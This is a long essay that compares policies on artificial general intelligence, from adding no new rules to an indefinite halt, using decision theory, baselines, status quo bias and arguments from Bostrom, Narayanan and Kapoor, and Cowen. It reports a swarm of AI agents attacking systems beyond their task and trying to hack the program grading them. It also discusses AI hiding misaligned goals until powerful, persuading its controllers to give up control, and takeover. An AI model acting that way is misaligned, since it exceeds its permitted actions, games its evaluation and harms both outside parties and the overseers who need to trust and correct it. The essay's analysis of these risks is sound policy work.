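# Does doing nothing about AGI beat the alternatives? Comparing policies under deep uncertainty

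## The choice and the options on the table

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are trying to build such systems, and governments must decide what, if anything, to do about it. The options range from adding no rules to stopping development, and nobody can confidently predict the results of any of them.

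People use both terms loosely in everyday use. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the sponsors of one bill in the US Congress count a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump has told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". In a US government document, the phrase may therefore cover any AI.

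The hopes and fears about AGI both stem from its ability to do intellectual work, which could be used to find new drugs or holes in a power grid's defenses. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written at length about both. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he wrote that a year or two more of the present trend would likely bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also listed its risks, including loss of control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

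Thomas Larsen and five fellow forecasters are gloomier. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, they say they do not expect humans to keep effective control if companies keep racing to superintelligence. They think even AI that did what its makers wanted would leave a tiny group of people with unprecedented power. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that systems built on large language models will never rival human intelligence, and has likened their intelligence to a cat's, as To Vima reported in June 2026. If he is right, AGI needs some further invention and the choice is less urgent.

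### Six options

The main proposals, from the least intervention to the most, are these:

1. No new policy. Governments add no rules or agreements on AGI, and development goes on under existing laws and incentives. The Trump administration comes closest to this position, since it prefers a voluntary accord to legislation.
2. Pacing. Domestic rules or company commitments slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei is a leading advocate, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft said yes within hours of the September essay, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.
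3. A leading developer spends its lead on safety. The company in front slows down by itself and uses the months it has in hand to make its systems safer. Anthropic has taken small steps of this kind.
4. Action to slow a rival country, mainly by denying it advanced chips. Amodei backs three bills to restrain China's access, and so does the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
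5. A verified slowdown. Countries agree to slow AI development, with inspection so that each side can check the other. The AI Futures Project recommends such a deal between the United States and China, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections.
6. An indefinite halt. Work on the most capable ("frontier") models stops with no date for restarting. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something close to it: a ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.

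One sense of "doing nothing" is adopting no new policy, which would leave existing laws in force. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, more than a year ago. New York and Illinois also have transparency laws. Such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Companies also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

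Some of the options can be combined. Amodei's plan includes pacing at home, chip controls against China and an attempt at a deal with Beijing. One measure can also achieve the aim of another. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. It matters because a leader has only its lead to use for safety, and that lead is short. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American labs are usually only a few months apart and that China is seldom more than a year behind them.

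### Where the choice stands in December 2026

In a September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI, Amodei wrote, had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

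Amodei also answered an old objection to slowing down: "what would you do with the extra time?" He argued that there was no good reply in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, but that current models are worth studying. In his view, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). The case for pacing depends heavily on this point, since a delay that nobody uses well only postpones the danger.

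The September plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation. It again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

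Stanton (2026) lists the five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or even internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help improve the next one. The last principle is pacing, which Parekh describes as thresholds that block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities.

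Anthropic has voluntarily started doing some of this. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and it is holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These steps put Anthropic at some disadvantage in a close race, but Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, and the company can drop them at any time.

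The White House has asked for less. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also seeks no mandatory requirements, although it concedes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has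 outpaced several practices for managing risk.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress besides the Sanders and Casar proposal. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing, since a federal standards center could limit how fast a company's capabilities may grow. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and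 Amodei's warning about the swarm concerned the next six to twelve months.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction" and might cooperate. Unless a federal bill becomes law, AI development will continue by default under state law, ordinary liability and the companies' own promises.

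### Who should set the pace

Even people who want a slowdown disagree about who should be in charge of it. OpenAI said in June that the decision should not fall to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The sharpest reply to Amodei's September essay was *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026). He accepted that Amodei was sincere but still thought it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation.

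Karpf's main example was the embedded evaluator. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can fine a bank that resists. Karpf argued that without that force, the outcome depends on how much evaluators are paid and by whom. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for engineering jobs, while evaluators on equal pay would be paid by the same funders who are deeply invested in the company. Karpf expected a failure like that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to check Enron.

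This suspicion gained some support in October, when *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would arguably have made it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model.

By the end of November Amodei had moved some way toward the critics. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he writes in the second essay, since a single defector could put the public at risk. He now wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, with liability left intact. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but objects to the strategy behind them. He argues that by racing to the front to set a good example, Anthropic gives its rivals a reason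 to race too. Karpf's worry about who drafts the rules also still applies. Pacing under rules the companies can revise is therefore a different option from pacing under rules a government enforces, and evidence for one may not apply to the other. None of this supports having no new policy.

### The parts of a decision

Decision theory, the study of how to choose, splits a problem like this into parts. The options are the things the chooser can do. The states of the world are facts the chooser does not control and may not know. Each combination of an option and a state gives an outcome. The chooser needs a probability for each state and a value for each outcome.

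Take a traveler who is buying a train ticket for a meeting that may move to another day. A fixed ticket costs $100, and if the meeting moves the traveler must buy a second one, for $200 in all. A flexible ticket costs $140 whatever happens. There are two options, two states (the meeting moves or it does not) and four outcomes. The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, with each weighted by the probability of its state:

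EV(option) = p(state 1) × value(option, state 1) + p(state 2) × value(option, state 2) + …

If the meeting has a 10 percent chance of moving, the fixed ticket has an expected cost of 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $200 = $110, which is less than the cost of the flexible one. At 50 percent, its expected cost rises to $150, and the flexible ticket is cheaper. The two cost the same at 40 percent. A traveler who has no idea whether the chance is 10 or 50 percent cannot use this method to choose, even if they know every price.

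For AGI, the options are the six above, or combinations of them. The states include how hard it is to make AI safe, whether current methods lead to AGI at all, and whether China's government would keep an agreement. In decision theory, a catastrophe is an outcome, and its probability can differ from one option to the next, although people often talk as if that probability were a state. Amodei's November essay argues that the odds depend partly on what developers and governments do, contrary to the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A rival's speed can be partly a state and partly an outcome. If Lifland and colleagues are right about copying, part of China's progress results from American policy, and the United States has to take only the rest as given.

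Amodei called a pause both "undesirable" and "infeasible." The first is a reason to rank it low, while the second is a reason to exclude it altogether, and whether excluding it is fair depends on who is choosing. No single company can halt the world's AI development, and Congress cannot order China to stop, but two governments acting together have choices that neither has alone. In June, Anthropic itself endorsed a pause on the condition that well-resourced labs in several countries stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

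The question of whether doing nothing about AGI beats the alternatives doesn't specify which alternatives or whose outcomes count. Adopting no new policy might be better than a halt but worse than pacing, so an argument against halting does not by itself show that governments should leave things alone. The answer could also differ for shareholders, Americans, everyone now alive and people not yet born. For example, a future in which a few executives control a well-behaved superintelligence might be very good for those executives.

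The last thing to specify is the rule for ranking the options. If there is a 10 percent chance that a traveler will change dates, expected value favors the fixed ticket, but a traveler with only $150 in the bank may sensibly buy the flexible one to avoid a worst case they couldn't pay for. The question is therefore whether adopting no new policy ranks above every other option open to a given chooser, for a stated group of people and by a stated rule, so a single better option is enough to make the answer no.

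## What doing nothing means

People use "doing nothing about AGI" to mean three things. A government may add no policy while companies go on building (the "no new policy" option), nobody may build AGI at all, or a decision-maker may wait for more information before choosing. The first two are close to opposites. If anything like today's methods can produce AGI, a world with no new policy will probably get it. Keeping everyone from building it would probably take an indefinite halt, the most demanding of the six options.

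The effect of waiting depends on who waits. While Congress waits, companies keep training models, so for now waiting has the same effect as deciding against any new policy. A company that waits before training or releasing a model slows AI development or deployment. In both cases, waiting differs from neglect only if whoever is waiting can learn something in the meantime and will still be able to act on it.

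### An argument that switches meanings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, denies that going without superintelligence is safe. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it works, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they have about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

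(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 percent.

"Doing nothing" can mean never building superintelligence or adding no policy. Someone could argue that doing nothing leads to 170,000 deaths a day, so the government should do nothing to slow the companies down, but this argument switches from the first meaning to the second. The 97 percent threshold does not apply to a policy that delays the launch and makes it safer.

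Suppose that launching today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that two years of pacing would cut the risk to 10 percent. Launching today gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting two years gives more, about 0.95 × 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,200 years, even though about 5 percent of people would die of other causes during the delay. If the delay cut the risk only to 18 percent, launching today would give more expected years. The choice between pacing and no new policy therefore depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, which can't be learned by comparing launch with never building. Bostrom recognizes this and models delays separately.

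### The beliefs behind ignoring the risk

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with AGI and sorts the "do nothing" proposals into three groups. Some writers thought AGI too distant to deserve attention. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, called worrying about it an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from more immediate threats. Others expected AGI but saw little risk in it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and a coauthor argued that its dangers would be no worse than those of other technologies. A few writers did not mind if AGI destroyed humanity. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis reasoned that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant on a cosmic scale. The survey lists giving up AGI research under a separate heading, so it does not count that as doing nothing.

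They concluded that completely ignoring the risk requires confidence in at least one of four beliefs:

1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI would pose no major risk.
3. Very little effective work can be done yet.
4. It would not matter if AGI destroyed humanity.

They responded to the belief that AGI is remote by pointing out that experts disagreed too widely for anyone to be confident either way. They also compared AGI with asteroids. Even a high estimate puts the chance of a civilization-threatening impact in the next century at about 0.1 percent, yet most people still think asteroid defense is worth studying.

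Since then, it has become harder to believe that AGI is remote. The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, although LeCun's doubts about language models would suggest it will take longer. The case that it is too early to do useful work has also weakened, if Amodei is right that researchers can learn a lot from current models.

Refuting the four beliefs defeats complacency, but the case for no new policy needs a separate answer, because a person can reject all four beliefs and still favor it. A government could act on the risk by paying for safety research without adding any rules. Somebody might also think AGI is near and dangerous, but expect the available rules to cost too much or make the danger worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned expense as a possible reason to do nothing, but they left it off their list.

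### Inaction in official appraisals

Governments routinely compare proposals with inaction, and they have written rules for describing what inaction means. American agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, the baseline is the agency's best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule. The agency has to consider how the market will evolve, what outside factors will change and which other regulations are coming.

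Agencies have often done this badly. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, graded the baselines that agencies used from 2008 to 2010 and gave them an average of 2.4 points out of 5. Of 72 rules, 19 scored zero or one, meaning the agency gave no clear baseline or asserted one without evidence.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but President Trump ordered its return in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

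American environmental law requires agencies to study a "no action" alternative alongside a proposed project. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) gave the term two meanings. When an agency updates a land management plan, no action means the current management continues. When somebody wants approval for a project, it means the project does not go ahead. Agencies also had to include other people's predictable responses. If refusing permission for a railroad would lead to a new road and more trucks, those were part of the no-action alternative.

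The council has since withdrawn this guidance, and in 2025 it removed the regulations that the guidance explained. The act itself still contains the requirement. Congress amended the act in 2023 to make agencies analyze any negative environmental effects of not going ahead.

Both of the council's meanings can apply to AGI. If Congress considers a new rule and does nothing, companies remain free to build, but under a licensing law such as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a new model would stay off the market if the licensing agency did nothing.

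The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising policies, uses the term "business as usual" and stresses that this "does not mean doing nothing". People and organizations will keep pursuing their own aims, and public bodies will keep spending their budgets. Under the guide's rules, an option that fails to meet the government's objectives drops off the shortlist, except for business as usual, which always stays as a benchmark. The guide says officials should usually state its costs and benefits in absolute terms rather than set them to zero. That is sensible for AGI too, because a table that shows no new policy as a row of zeros makes it look harmless, even if the analyst expects harm.

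The same guide separates what a policy adds from what would have happened anyway, which it calls deadweight. Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If it would have kept that promise anyway, a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 46 to 76 days in its case. If it would have dropped the promise under pressure from rivals, the law would add the full 60 to 90 days. Any estimate of the law's effect therefore depends on a guess about what Anthropic would do without it.

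### Why a baseline is a forecast

In *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, the economist Dale Whittington illustrates this with an unregulated pollutant whose emissions are rising, with high, medium and low forecasts of future levels. If the analyst assumes that emissions will stay where they are, a cap at today's level appears to achieve nothing. Under any of the three forecasts, the cap prevents some emissions, and under the high one it prevents a lot. Assuming that conditions will stay the same is also a forecast, and Whittington thinks it is seldom a good one.

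Limits on AI capabilities work the same way. If the analyst compares them with a world in which today's models stay as they are, the limits will seem to have drawbacks and few benefits, because most of the danger they address comes from models that do not exist yet. The same comparison would also understate the benefits of AI, since most of the cures Amodei hopes for depend on future models too.

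The baseline also changes as companies and governments act, including those abroad. A later law requiring outside auditors will add less if the companies meet the deadlines in the White House accord than if they miss them. If Lifland and colleagues are right that Chinese companies copy American ones, a forecast of China's progress under no new policy has to include what Chinese companies would learn from unrestrained American labs. An analyst who held China's progress fixed in every comparison would then overstate how much a slowdown would help China catch up.

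Forecasters who disagree about AI will also disagree about the baseline. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead and not to slow down on its own, so almost any workable slowdown looks attractive by comparison. If LeCun is right about language models, rules against losing control of AGI would bring paperwork and delays with little benefit. Whittington recommends using several baselines as standard practice. One reason is that an analyst can choose a baseline to get a preferred answer, which is harder to hide when the analysis presents several.

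Whittington also warns that "costs of inaction" can mean different things. Suppose cyberattacks do $10 billion of damage a year now, and will do $100 billion without a new policy and $70 billion with one. The cost of inaction could be $30 billion (what the policy would save), $90 billion (how much worse things will get) or $100 billion (the total damage to come). Only the $30 billion figure helps anyone decide whether to adopt the policy. Advocates may prefer the larger figures, but those include damage that the policy would not prevent.

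### Zero point, option and default

In a decision, doing nothing can be the baseline for measuring effects, one of the options, or the default if nobody agrees on anything else. Confusing these roles biases the comparison in its favor.

As a zero point, it makes no difference to a ranking by expected value. Take two options and two equally likely states, with invented values:

| Option | AI is easy to make safe | AI is hard to make safe | Expected value |
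|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pacing | 80 | 30 | 55 |

Pacing is ahead by 5. Now measure everything from no new policy, by subtracting 100 from both options in the easy state and 0 from both in the hard one. No new policy scores zero in each state, while pacing scores −20 and +30, which averages +5. The gap is the same as before. In general, if b₁ and b₂ are the baseline's values in the two states, then

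new EV(option) = old EV(option) − [p(state 1) × b₁ + p(state 2) × b₂].

The bracket is the same for every option, so it lowers all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. This holds as long as the analyst subtracts the same number from every option within a state and the choice of option does not change the probabilities of the states.

This result does not hold under loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that their typical subject weighted losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. A factor of two is enough to show the effect. If the baseline is no new policy, pacing loses 20 in the easy state, which counts as 40, and gains 30 in the hard one. Its average is −5, so having no new policy is better. If the baseline is pacing, having no new policy gains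 20 in the easy state and loses 30 in the hard one, which counts as 60. Its average is −20, so pacing is better. A loss-averse government would therefore keep whichever policy it already had, even though the outcomes are the same in both cases. This is a poor way to choose between policies, even if it describes how many voters will feel about them.

Doing nothing should be judged by its outcomes, like any other option. A comparison should include it whenever the decision-maker could choose it. Leaving it out can change how a few decision rules rank the remaining options.

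A default can prevail even if nobody thinks it best. If Congress deadlocks, or the president vetoes what it passes, the country gets no new federal law, although a majority may have wanted one. The default also affects bargaining. If talks on a verified slowdown failed, the United States and China would go on racing, so the government that minds the race less can hold out for better terms. Lawmakers can change defaults, for example by giving a rule an expiry date or by requiring a license. The present default of no new policy reflects how American institutions work and is very little evidence of whether it is wise.

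### Does inaction deserve a head start?

Many people feel, perhaps partly because of a bias, that changing things needs a justification and leaving them alone does not. If they are right, doing nothing should win when the arguments are close.

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave 486 students a series of decision problems. In one, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read that they had inherited cash, while others read that much of the money was already in one of the four investments and that switching would cost almost nothing in taxes and fees. Across the problems, an option tended to attract more students when it was the existing arrangement. The pattern also appeared in real decisions. The median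 member of a large retirement plan for American academics had never changed how their contributions were divided. *Revisiting Status Quo Bias* (2021), by Qinyu Xiao and colleagues, repeated four of the problems with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found strong support for the effect in three.

It is less clear which side status quo bias helps for AGI. People attached to existing policy will lean toward no new policy, while people attached to the world as it is, with humans doing most of the intellectual work, may lean toward halting AGI development.

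Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and the subjects said how many vaccine deaths they would tolerate. Anyone who cared only about survival would accept any number below 10. Many subjects set a much lower limit, and the average among the reluctant subjects was about 5. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, even though the flu would kill 4 more. Subjects who answered as policymakers deciding for many children showed the same reluctance.

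In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003), Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that earlier questions had measured the bias badly, and they found little sign of it in their own studies. If the bias is real, officials may be too slow to adopt a policy with visible victims, such as patients whose cure arrives late, even when the policy would save more people than it harmed.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect such attachments in *The Reversal Test* (2006). When someone thinks it would be bad to move a quantity in one direction, the test is to ask whether it would be good to move it in the other. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad must believe the present level is close to the best available, and should be able to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

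Some opponents of slowing AI development would gladly speed it up, with subsidies or by repealing state laws, so they aren't defending the present speed. Opponents who would also reject a speedup have more to explain, because they are defending a speed that nobody chose. It resulted from chip supply, investor enthusiasm and competition between companies. If Amodei is right that development has accelerated since the summer, anyone who thought the pace was about right in the spring and still thinks so now has approved two very different speeds.

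Bostrom and Ord accept that a change may have transition costs or carry risks of its own, and these can be good reasons to keep the status quo. A new regulator costs money, and a clumsy limit could drive research to less careful developers. These are specific drawbacks to weigh against the benefits of pacing, and people can check them against evidence. Advocates of pacing must similarly explain why they favor slowing down a little but not a lot. Amodei's objections to a pause, about lost benefits and authoritarian rivals, are one answer.

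Bostrom and Ord also devised a "double reversal" test for people who object to a change because of its transition costs. An AI version might begin with a glut of cheap chips that doubles the pace of development, so governments introduce a speed limit that restores the old pace. Then the glut ends. If governments keep the limit, AI will develop more slowly than it did at the start, and lifting the limit would now take a new decision. Someone who would keep it has a reason to support pacing today, unless the transition costs of introducing a limit are very large. If they would lift it instead, they object to the slower pace and not merely to change.

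Another argument for inaction is that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people from drowning. She argued that they may leave a sixth person to die elsewhere if they cannot save everyone, but may not run over somebody trapped on the road to reach the five, even though one person dies in either case. If Foot is right, the reluctant parents in the vaccine study may have been following a moral principle, even if they applied it too strictly.

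The distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it can be made to fit public decisions quite well. If a government adds no policy and a company's AI kills people, the company does the harm and the government fails to prevent it. If a government halts AI by force and patients die because they lack a drug that AI would have found, the government is more like someone who stops a rescue boat from leaving the harbor, because it blocked the treatment but did not cause the disease. Citizens have good reason to demand a stronger justification for harm the state does through its police and prisons than for harm it fails to prevent.

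Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule objected to this kind of reasoning in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), arguing that a government always chooses between possible sets of rules and so cannot escape responsibility by calling one of them inaction. AI companies already depend on contracts, patents and property rights that the state enforces. A government also has a duty to protect its people, and people judge a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer more harshly than a passerby who does the same. These objections weaken the moral case for inaction but don't remove it, because forbidding something still takes more coercion than permitting it.

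The same distinction that makes a government hesitate to impose a halt should make a company hesitate to build, because a developer that releases a dangerous system does harm, while one that holds it back at worst fails to provide a benefit. For governments, the distinction counts most against an indefinite halt, which would block every rescue that frontier AI might bring. It counts less against pacing, which would delay some rescues, and hardly at all against requiring companies to report serious incidents.

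## The arguments for adding no policy, premise by premise

A moral presumption or a bias toward inaction can tip a close decision, but the decision is close only if there are good arguments for inaction. Four arguments are common: AGI's risks are low, nobody can foresee the results of any policy, someone will build AGI whatever governments do, and intervention would backfire. People often make several of these arguments at once, although they are hard to reconcile. For example, someone who thinks the results are unforeseeable has no basis for predicting that intervention will backfire.

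### The risks are low

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A normal technology, in their sense, can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but it does so gradually and under human control. Extended into a case for no new policy, the argument goes:

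1. AI does good and harm mainly when people deploy it, and much less when researchers invent better methods.
2. Deployment in work that matters takes decades.
3. People will stay in control, because organizations give a system important tasks only after it has done well at lesser ones.
4. Ordinary tools such as liability, industry safety rules and cybersecurity can therefore handle AI's risks.
5. Governments already have enough of these tools in place.

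Conclusion: governments should add no policy on AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first four claims and reject the fifth. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence but want several other new policies.

Their evidence for slow deployment is historical. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign them around the production line. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but that took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

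The most striking AI results of 2026 do not refute this, because they came in mathematics. Mathematics is more like chess than driving, since a computer can check a proof and a wrong one harms nobody. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of another old conjecture five hours apart that same week.

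The proofs do count against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations, that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. They thought it would not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Superhuman persuasion would damage their theory most, since an AI that had it might persuade the people controlling it to give up that control.

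Slow adoption doesn't protect against people who can use AI right away. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt new tools. They think defenders can keep up if they have the same AI, but they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. AI companies don't have to wait either, because they can use new models in their own research. A program was grading the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers, so the agents were presumably still in training or testing, and slow adoption in the wider economy did nothing to prevent the attack.

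Narayanan doubts that AI doing AI research will produce a sudden jump. In a September 2026 note, he pointed out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need human engineers and release software only moderately faster. He made an exception for a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. Human control could break down in such a loop, which he called arguably a better target for regulation than computing power. Amodei's proposed speed limit targets much the same process. Narayanan had already said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the "normal technology" view is right "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement upsets it.

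The claim that people will stay in control depends on whether small tests predict behavior in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they gave it anything important to do. This would catch a clumsy system, but not one that behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. One of their main disagreements with people who fear a misaligned takeover (AI with unintended goals gaining lasting control over humanity) is whether these methods will work on systems much more capable than today's.

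Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the market rewards safety. Waymo had the best safety record among four self-driving car companies and became the leader, while Uber had to sell its unit and Cruise closed. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its license, and no American regulator can take away a company's license to build frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a market that did not reward safety, where it was hard to trace a harm to a product.

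The claim that governments already have enough tools is the weakest of the five, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals contradict it. They propose building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, through measures such as early warning systems, screening of synthetic biology orders, mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections. Some of these measures require only money, but the reporting duties and whistleblower protections are new rules. In 2026 they complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the debate support. They also warned that a government that neglects resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures, so by their argument adding no policy now makes heavy intervention more likely.

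Low catastrophic risk would also make other problems relatively more important. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, mass surveillance and job losses in particular occupations. A review in the legal journal Jotwell of their essay notes that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a technology may turn out to be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

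Someone could still defend all five claims, but they would have to argue that the state transparency laws, ordinary liability and the companies' own interest in safety are enough, even against the closed loop that worries Narayanan.

### Nobody can foresee the results

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, recommended "radical agnosticism" about AGI. He argued roughly as follows:

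1. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical new technology, as the histories of fire and the printing press show.
2. Every specific prediction about AGI, including human extinction, is therefore unlikely to come true.
3. The stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option.
4. AI offers immense benefits and could prolong American leadership, whereas waiting would give China more influence over the technology, and no international agreement is in reach.

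Conclusion: go ahead.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect from it, and few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

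Alexander rejected three ways of inferring low risk from ignorance. The first is to extrapolate from past inventions, none of which wiped out humanity. But AGI might have more in common with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and Alexander counts about a dozen cases among human ancestors in which the newcomers replaced their predecessors. We cannot tell from the record which comparison is right. The second is to give extinction a 1 percent chance because it is only one of 100 possible outcomes, but that figure depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. The third is to treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Doctors made this mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they gave false reassurance because no study had yet shown that the virus spread between people.

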